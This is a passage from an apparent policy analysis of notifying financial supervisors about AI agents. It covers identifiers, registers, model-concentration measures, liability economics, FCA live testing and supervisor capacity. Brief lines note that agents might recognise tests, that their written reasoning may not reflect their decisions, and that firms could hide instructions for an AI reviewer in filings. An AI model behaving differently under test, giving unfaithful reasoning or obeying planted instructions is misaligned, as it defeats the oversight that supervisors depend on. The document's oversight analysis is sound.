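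Chan and colleagues propose three remedies. An agent identifier is a label attached to an agent's actions, such as a line of code in each payment request. Real-time monitoring flags problems while the agent is working, and activity logs keep a record for investigators. Chan and colleagues say these options need more study, and they do not call for immediate adoption.

An agent's identifier could link to an "agent card" that describes the underlying system, the agent's own tools and permissions, and the people and companies behind it. In one example, members of the public report an agent running financial scams. The regulator matches the identifier in the transactions to the card, then asks the company that runs the agent to investigate it or shut it down.

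A filing could serve as that card. When Alder filed, the supervisor could issue a number, as Indian exchanges do for trading algorithms, and Alder could attach it to every payment. If the agent then paid someone £3,000, anyone with access to the payment data and the filing could see that it had broken its £2,000 limit. Filings and identifiers are more useful together, because an identifier alone shows who acted but not what they were supposed to do.

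Logs raise more serious privacy problems. A complete record of an agent that pays someone's bills would reveal that person's doctor, landlord and politics. Chan and colleagues suggest giving each authority the least detailed data it needs, such as totals instead of individual records. Totals are often enough for early action. A supervisor worried about a bank run needs to know how much money agents running on each model are withdrawing every hour, but not the customers' names.

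Kurshan and colleagues propose that regulators run their own software to collect anonymised data from many firms and look for signs of collusion or instability. This could catch some of the harms that no filing can show because they appear only in operation. But someone must still be able to intervene because, as Kolt (2026) observes, monitoring identifies problems without penalising or preventing them. Kolt also worked on both Chan's paper and the agent index.

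In Kolt's view, agents also have an advantage over human employees because developers can make them record everything they do. The record should cover actions as well as explanations. Many agents write out their reasoning as they work, but Kolt cautions that this text may not reflect how they reached a decision.

Legal scholars have proposed public registers of agents. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that governments should build registration and identification systems for agents as well as write rules for their conduct. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) treats identification as the fundamental problem, because an injured person must first find out "Which AI did it?"

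Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, sets out the clearest scheme, with three levels modelled on company registration:

- Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier.
- Standard registration adds a description and gives the owner legal protections, including limited liability, as a reason to register.
- Full registration requires a surety bond, which is money set aside for claims, and a contract that lays down how to settle disputes.

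According to Blycha and colleagues, the description at the standard level includes the agent's function, its deployer, the data it may use and its degree of autonomy, which overlap with several fields of a filing. They also describe a proposal by Avishka Wickramaratna, published by the crypto-wallet company Ledger, that is closer to what a financial supervisor would want. Its "permission envelope" records an agent's spending limits, the assets it may hold, whether it may borrow or delegate, and when its authority expires.

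Werbach expects registration to support an insurance market and to spread without a government mandate. Limited liability would probably appeal most to firms with risky agents, the ones a supervisor most wants to see on a register. It could also make those firms less careful. Werbach would let courts set the protection aside in some cases, and the bond would pay at least part of the claims. Both measures apply after the harm, so a supervisor would still need its own powers to act earlier.

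Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu report a design that participants developed at a workshop in August 2026. Each agent would register with a third party and receive a pseudonymous identifier, which could be traced to a responsible person or company but would not name them in every transaction. An "agent profile" would list the model, the tests it had undergone, the provider, the person or company it acts for, what it may do and who approved that. A shop selling a £5 book could ignore this information, while a bank asked to transfer a large sum could check several items.

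The profile contains nearly everything a supervisor would need to act early, but the supervisor might not see it in time. To protect privacy, a neutral third party could hold the sensitive parts and disclose them only through a legal process after an agent had caused harm. That is sensible for a private person's shopping agent, but the supervisor of a bank should be able to read the profile of its payments agent before anything goes wrong, and a bank has a much weaker claim to anonymity than a private person.

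A register entry can contain little information about an agent. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines ERC-8004, a standard in use for registering agents on Ethereum-compatible blockchains. Each agent gets a unique token that its owner can transfer to someone else. The agent's description sits in a separate file outside the blockchain, and the owner can register the agent first and add the link to that file later. A supervisor's register would therefore need to reject entries that lack a description and require a new notice when an agent gets a new owner.

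Governments have only begun to act. Estonia decided in June to develop its identity codes, which would let agents act for people and companies within limits that others can verify and audit, according to the Estonian government's *Prime Minister Michal* (2026). In the United States, a proposed AI AGENT Act would direct the federal standards institute to identify technical standards for authenticating agents, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. Either measure could make agents easier to recognise, but neither description mentions a duty to notify a financial supervisor before launch.

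### Measuring dependence on shared models

Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Kurshan and colleagues likewise see finance as heavily dependent on a few suppliers' models, and so vulnerable to attacks on those models. Supplier registers can show which companies are involved, but a supervisor would need the model field to measure the dependence properly.

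Suppose 40 banks each file for one agent. Model A appears in 26 filings, Model B in eight and Model C in six, so their shares are 65%, 20% and 15%. The Herfindahl index, which competition authorities use to measure concentration, is the sum of the squared shares:

0.65² + 0.20² + 0.15² = 0.4225 + 0.04 + 0.0225 = 0.485

The index would be 1 if every bank used the same model and 0.025 if all 40 used different ones. A result of 0.485 means that two filings drawn at random with replacement would list the same model 48.5% of the time. This is about as concentrated as an even split between two models.

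Nobody has established the level of concentration at which shared AI models threaten financial stability. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market with a concentration index above 0.18 as highly concentrated, but that threshold concerns competition between sellers. With only three models, the index can't fall below 0.33, so almost any realistic result would look alarming. The index is more useful for tracking change, such as a rise from 0.485 to 0.6 in a year.

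The result also depends heavily on what the supervisor counts:

| Method of counting | Index |
|---|---|
| Each filing counts once | 0.485 |
| Filings count by daily limit, which is £50 million for each agent on Model C and £1 million for every other agent | 0.81 |
| Versions count as separate models, and half of Model A's agents run on an older version | 0.27 |
| Models in the same company's data centres count as one, and that company hosts Models A and B | 0.745 |

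Model C appears in the fewest filings, but its six agents may move £300 million of the £334 million total. A supervisor that looked only at the first row would have prepared for another model to fail, even though far more money depends on Model C.

The right row depends on the danger. Versions should count separately if a fault exists only in the newest version of Model A, but if the whole family has the same weakness, separating them makes the banks look safer than they are. For a power cut, the data centre matters more than the model. Backups matter too. If all 26 banks on Model A planned to switch to Model B in an emergency, 34 of the 40 agents would end up on one model.

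The index can't show whether agents behave alike. Two agents on Model A might do opposite things because their banks gave them different instructions, while agents on different models might react to the same news in the same way. The index also omits agents that nobody filed. It can go out of date quickly, since nine of the 30 products in Staufer and colleagues' index let customers choose between models from different companies.

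A joint test would measure behaviour more directly. The supervisor could give all 40 banks the same scenario, such as a rumour that a medium-sized lender is in trouble, and ask how much money their agents would have moved in the first hour. The test would have the usual weaknesses of tests, and the models might recognise that they were being tested. But if the 26 agents on Model A all emptied their accounts at that lender while the others waited, the result would give the supervisor a much better reason to cap withdrawals than an index of 0.485 does.

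## When is notification better than a licence, supervised testing or liability after harm?

Notification makes most sense for AI agents that could do more damage than their owners could repay, or whose victims would be unlikely to claim compensation. Liability after harm is usually cheaper for small, reversible mistakes, while a few very powerful agents may justify the extra cost of a licence. Whether notification is worthwhile depends mostly on what share of the reported agents is dangerous, which nobody yet knows. It also depends on supervisors reading the filings, and many say they lack the skills to assess AI.

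### When rules in advance beat liability

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Steven Shavell, 1983) compares liability with safety rules that apply before any accident. It identifies four factors for choosing between them: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put the first three into mathematical form. A firm spends an amount x on care, and an accident that does harm h happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. Society does best when x + p(x)h is as small as possible. But a firm that has assets y, and whose victims sue with probability q, minimises a different sum:

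x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

The term min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets, because a firm can't pay more than it has. Suppose an agent could do £200 million of harm, the firm that owns it has £50 million, and victims sue half the time. The firm then expects to pay £25 million per accident, an eighth of the harm. A test that cut the chance of an accident by one percentage point would be worth £2 million to society but only £250,000 to the firm, so the firm would skip the test if it cost £1 million.

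A safety rule avoids this problem, because the firm must comply whether or not anyone would sue. But in Shavell's model the regulator can't tell how risky each firm is, so it sets one standard based on the average risk. Low-risk firms then spend too much on care and high-risk firms too little. Shavell concludes that it is generally best to combine a moderate standard for everyone with liability that makes the riskier firms do more. Liability adds nothing if it is too weak to make any firm exceed the standard.

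A notification duty doesn't fit this model well, since a firm can fill in a form without taking any more care. Its main use is to show the regulator which firms pose above-average risk, so that the regulator can require more of them. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer similarly think that, in industries where innovation benefits society more than the innovator, it may be worth gathering information in advance about how risky firms are and basing safety standards on it.

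### The four conditions applied to agents

A bank normally knows more than its supervisor about its own agent, including what the agent does and which customers rely on it. This favours liability, at least for mistakes that stay within one firm. Shavell also considers a risk that is common to all firms but known only to the regulator. If firms underestimate the risk, liability alone leaves them too careless, and a rule can correct this. A flaw in a widely used model could be such a risk, but supervisors can't recognise it either until they know which firms use the model.

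Firms differ widely in their ability to pay for harm. A large bank can refund a few thousand misdirected payments, whereas a start-up with £500,000 might fail after a single weekend of such errors. Neither could pay for a bank run that its agent had helped to start. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) lists minimum asset requirements and safety regulation among the possible responses to firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause. Requiring a start-up to hold insurance might therefore serve some of the purposes of a notification filing, provided the insurer examined the agent.

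The chance of a claim depends on whether victims notice the harm. If a savings agent picks slightly worse accounts and costs each of 100,000 customers £5, the total harm is £500,000, but hardly anyone will complain. Customers do notice when an agent sends their rent to a stranger, often before any supervisor could. In the UK, they can take complaints about authorised firms to a free ombudsman, but that option may not exist if the agent comes from a technology company. Mills found that around 26% of UK adults trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, and that there is little awareness that the formal routes to redress won't apply.

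Administrative costs generally favour liability, because nobody has to pay them until something goes wrong. A notification duty costs money for every agent it covers, including those that never harm anyone. The chapter *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* therefore favours lawsuits for very unlikely events. When harm does occur, though, liability is expensive to administer. Shavell cites estimates that the system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that a victim receives.

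### A break-even test

On direct losses alone, notification is worthwhile if:

cost per filing < share of filings that are harmful × chance that review spots the harm × chance that the supervisor acts in time × average loss avoided

Suppose, using invented figures, that firms send 400 filings a year and each costs £15,000, including the supervisor's time, for a total of £6 million. If 1% of the filings describe agents that would do harm, there are four such agents a year. If reviewers spot 30% of these and stop half of those in time, they stop an average of 0.6 a year. The filings then recover their cost only if each agent stopped would have caused an average loss of at least £10 million.

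Because the inputs multiply, doubling any one of the three probabilities or halving the cost halves the break-even loss. The inputs differ in how uncertain they are. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at the values above.

| Input | Starting value | Plausible range | Break-even loss over that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per filing | £15,000 | £5,000 to £30,000 | £3.3 million to £20 million |
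| Share harmful | 1% | 5% to 0.1% | £2 million to £100 million |
| Chance of spotting the harm | 30% | 60% to 10% | £5 million to £30 million |
| Chance of acting in time | 50% | 90% to 20% | £5.6 million to £25 million |

The share of harmful filings matters most, because it could easily be ten times lower than the starting value. There is no good way to estimate it yet, since none of the public incidents clearly involves an agent that a supervised firm had decided to launch. But lawmakers can influence it by changing what triggers a filing. If a narrower trigger cut filings to 100 and still caught three of the four harmful agents, the share would rise to 3% and the break-even loss would fall to £3.3 million.

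Citigroup lost $48 million in its 2022 accident and Knight Capital lost more than $460 million, both well above the threshold. But an agent allowed to move at most £1 million a day would have to lose its entire limit every day for ten days to do £10 million of damage, so a £15,000 filing would rarely be worthwhile.

A shorter form would lower the break-even loss. The PRA expects a supplier notice to take a firm less than a day, so a one-page notice about an agent might cost £1,500 in all. The break-even loss would then be £1 million. If reviewers spotted only 10% of harmful agents from the short form, the break-even loss would be £3 million, still far below the original £10 million.

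The test leaves out false alarms. If reviewers also raised concerns about 5% of the 396 harmless agents, they would delay about 20 good launches a year to catch 1.2 bad ones. At £200,000 per delay, this would add £4 million in costs and raise the break-even loss to £16.7 million. The supervisor could reduce this cost by letting firms launch while it asked questions, and halting launches only in cases such as an agent with no spending limit.

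It also omits some benefits. Firms might discover missing controls while filling in the form, or drop a reckless project because someone outside would see it. Wollmann similarly found that the prospect of review deterred mergers between competitors. A map of shared models also has some value, even if no single filing looks dangerous. The FCA likewise could not put a monetary value on the main benefits of its supplier rules.

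### What a licence would add

A licence changes two inputs in the test. No agent can start until the authority has decided, so the authority always acts in time, and with a full assessment it might spot 60% of harmful agents instead of 30%. If 1% of agents are harmful and the average loss is £10 million, the expected saving per agent rises from £15,000 under notification to £60,000 under a licence. A licence is therefore better only if its extra cost, including the delay to good products, is below £45,000 per agent. If the average loss were £100 million, that limit would be £450,000.

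Licensing each agent therefore looks reasonable only where a single failure could be very large and hard to reverse, for instance if an agent could send unlimited amounts of a bank's own money to anyone. For ordinary products, waiting a few months for a licence could easily cost more than £45,000. British firms already need a licence to carry out regulated activities, so a second one for each agent would partly duplicate the first.

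Mills does not recommend licensing agents. He wants the FCA's AI Lab to build its own ability to assess models, but not to certify them. Certification would make every mistake more serious, because customers would tend to treat a certified agent as safe.

### AI Live Testing

Supervised testing lets an authority see the agent at work, which neither a form nor a licence application can do. The FCA's AI Live Testing is for firms with a mature trial version that they expect to launch soon (FCA, *AI Live Testing now open for applications*, 2026). Retail Banker International (2026) reported that the trials take place in a controlled live market with real customers.

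The first group of firms, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander, joined the FCA's testing in October 2025. Eight more, including Barclays, UBS, Experian and GoCardless, began testing in April 2026 (FCA, 2026). Their projects include payments by AI agents, credit score insights, investment support and money laundering checks. Testing should finish by the end of 2026, and the FCA plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027, so there are no results yet.

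According to *Live Updates*, an online digest of regulatory news, firms prepare information on the model, its context and risks, governance, human oversight, evaluation and controls. This is more than a short notice would contain. The work begins with discovery, followed by a check of the firm's testing framework and then tests of the system itself. The FCA and Advai, an AI testing company, advise the firms throughout.

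The FCA's testing scheme is far too small to replace notification, since testing 400 firms at eight a round would take 50 rounds. The FCA also selects participants from volunteers, so a careless lender is unlikely to be among them. Testing would work better as a second stage after notification, for agents whose filings left questions that the regulator could settle only with a trial, but this would first require funding for more places.

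### Monitoring and stronger liability

In a short emergency, an automatic limit inside the firm would act sooner than a supervisor using the kind of continuous post-launch monitoring that Mills recommends. Citigroup's accidental selling lasted about 14 minutes. In an emergency that short, a supervisor would have to notice the problem, find the right firm and reach someone who could stop the system before the selling ended. Supervisors can learn from a filing, before launch, whether the firm has an automatic limit.

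Monitoring would also burden firms. Mills says it would need timely, structured data from them, and expects smaller firms to need simpler systems or more time to adapt. A lender with one modest agent might well prefer filing a page once a year to sending the FCA a continuous stream of data.

Lawmakers could also strengthen liability. Shavell shows that if only one harm in four leads to a claim, courts could restore the incentive to take care by awarding four times the harm, provided the firm can pay. A firm that is liable only when negligent may take proper care with each agent but run too many of them, because it doesn't pay for the harm that still occurs. If it had to pay for all harm, even when it was careful, it would also have a reason to limit how many it runs.

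Liability also works only if the victim can identify someone to sue. Mills notes that AI systems have no legal personality in the UK, so the victim can't sue the agent and has to find the firm behind it. That is easy when the firm is a high-street bank, but may be nearly impossible when the agent is an anonymous trading program.

### Would anyone read the filings?

Filings that nobody reads impose costs without protecting anyone, and supervisors have too few people who can judge them. In a report issued by S&P Global, Fernández, Charnay and colleagues describe a December 2025 study of 148 financial supervisors worldwide. The study found that 56% had limited capacity to supervise technology-driven innovation, and 54% said they were not sufficiently able to assess or oversee AI tools.

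Supervisors are also short of data. PYMNTS's *Global Watchdogs Struggle to Track Risks From Advanced AI in Finance* (2026) reported that, of the 130 central banks and regulators in the Cambridge survey, only 24% collected information on the industry's use of AI and 43% had no plans to start within two years. A notification duty would give supervisors the data but worsen the shortage of skilled staff.

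Some checks need no expertise. If firms enter their limits and expected volumes as numbers, ordinary software can flag any agent that has no cap or whose expected payments exceed its cap. It can also count how many banks name the same backup model. A reviewer would then need to read closely only the filings that failed a check, plus a random sample of the rest.

AI can help supervisors review text. France's banking and insurance supervisor has a tool that reads the key information documents for life insurance products and ranks the products by complexity, so staff know which to check first. Fernández and colleagues also describe an Italian tool that cut the time to analyse green bond disclosures from four hours to ten minutes. At a central bank they interviewed, an AI agent cut a risk review from a week to less than a day. The supervisors reported these successes themselves, and faster reviews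 aren't necessarily better.

Few authorities have got that far. Only 2% of those in the December study had generative AI in sustained use, while 36% said it was not yet applicable to their work. In the Cambridge survey, about 28% of supervisors were at least piloting agentic AI, though Fernández and colleagues found that most such agents were assistants for low-risk tasks.

The FCA is moving towards using AI agents in its own work. *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (PYMNTS, 2026) linked regulators' interest in agents to their difficulty in hiring. In October, the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, suggested that agents could review cases, combine firms' returns and intelligence, and flag gaps for staff. *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (EconoTimes, 2026) noted that his draft speech gave no timetable and left judgements about AI-driven market manipulation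 to people. Mills would let agents sort firms' submissions, test the evidence and draft requests for information, but a person would approve any action.

Other authorities are working on surveillance tools. The CFTC's chairman said his agency was building AI to police markets (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*). *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reported on 4 December that agencies were using AI to monitor exposures and communications.

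Reading notifications better may not be enough if staff can't act on them in time. If AI raised the chance of spotting a harmful agent from 30% to 45%, the break-even loss in the example would fall from £10 million to £6.7 million. But if the extra warnings overwhelmed staff and they acted in time on only a quarter of the harmful cases they spotted, the break-even loss would rise to £13.3 million. Competent PRA staff read Citigroup's self-assessment in 2021, but the PRA still took ten months to send its detailed response.

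Using AI to read filings would also create new weaknesses. If the AI ran on the same model as the agent in the filing, it might overlook the same problems. A dishonest firm could hide instructions to the AI in its form, as fraudsters already do on web pages. Random checks by staff would catch some of these failures, but would take up some of the time that the tools seem to save.

### Silence, secrets and delay

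Firms and customers may take a supervisor's silence as approval. The FCA warns that it may not answer every supplier notice, but a company could still advertise that it had "notified the regulator", and a senior manager could cite an unanswered filing as evidence of care. The rules should therefore state that silence is not a finding of safety and that filing is not a defence to a claim. Schwartzstein and Shleifer would sometimes let compliance with a safety standard reduce or remove liability, but filing a notice does not in itself meet such a standard.

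A notice about an agent need not include source code, which trading firms fought to keep from the CFTC. Most of the useful fields, such as spending limits and contact details, aren't valuable to competitors, but they could be very useful to thieves. A leaked filing from Alder Bank, the invented firm in the earlier example, would show which agent had paid three fraudulent invoices in tests and that nobody reads its alerts at weekends. Fernández and colleagues found that data privacy and security were a top concern for both supervisors and the industry. Supervisors could limit the damage from a leak by leaving detailed test records with the firm and inspecting them there, but they would still need a well-protected database for the rest.

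Delay is a good argument against waiting periods but a weak one against notice itself, because under a notify-and-proceed rule a firm loses only the time it takes to complete the form. Rules that do impose a wait should exempt safety updates or let firms cover them in a plan filed in advance, so that firms don't postpone them.

### Small firms and firms abroad

A fixed cost falls hardest on small firms. A £15,000 filing would be negligible for Barclays, but it would take 5% of the annual revenue of a start-up that earns £300,000. It would be better to keep the form short and free for everyone, and to base any exemption on what the agent is permitted to do, than to exempt small firms. Small firms are the least able to pay for the harm they cause, so liability works worst for them, and supervisors watch them less closely than big banks.

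Firms might also move an agent abroad to avoid the duty. This would be easy if the duty depended on where the software runs, since a company can rent servers in another country within minutes. A duty based on where the customers are would be harder to avoid, because a British bank can't move its depositors. China's reporting rules similarly apply to investors who trade in Shanghai through Hong Kong. It would be harder to enforce the duty against a foreign technology company with British users but no British office, and the FCA would probably need help from banks or overseas supervisors.

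Liability can also drive activity away. In 1990, when the US Congress was about to remove the effective limit on what shipowners would pay for oil spills, Shell announced that it would cut back American oil shipments in its own vessels. A one-page notification form gives companies much less reason to leave a market than unlimited liability does, though nobody appears to have measured how AI companies would respond to such a form.

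### Existing principles or new rules?

British financial regulators mostly want to rely on the rules they have. The FCA told the Prime Minister that it would use existing frameworks to avoid additional AI regulations. Mills agrees that the framework "remains sound", and says respondents to his review wanted clearer guidance rather than a new system. The law firm Slaughter and May interprets this as ruling out a separate AI rulebook in *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026).

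In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, Rathi (2026) bases his case on the speed of change and wants the FCA to put more weight on competition, collaboration and awareness of system-wide risk. PYMNTS's *FCA Boss Warns AI is Moving Faster Than The Law* (2026) quotes him as saying in the speech, "Legislation will never keep up." This is a fair objection to writing a detailed notification form into an Act of Parliament, but it has less force if Parliament or the FCA creates a general duty and the FCA can change the questions as agents develop.

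Others are more open to tighter control. The law firm Burges Salmon notes that the Bank of England has raised the possibility of a framework designed for autonomous agents and sees a need for kill switches. Breeden says regulators must keep asking whether technology-neutral rules are still sufficient. In the United States, state attorneys general have pressed Congress to act. Slaughter and May questions, on practical grounds, whether supervisors can keep pace with the technology under any rules.

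None of them has specifically called for advance notice of AI agents, and their disagreement may matter less for a notification duty than it appears. Mills himself warns that regulators may lack the tools to handle harm that spreads from firm to firm. The FCA created its notices for outside suppliers within the existing framework, without a new regime for cloud computing or AI. It could probably do the same for agents at the firms it already supervises.
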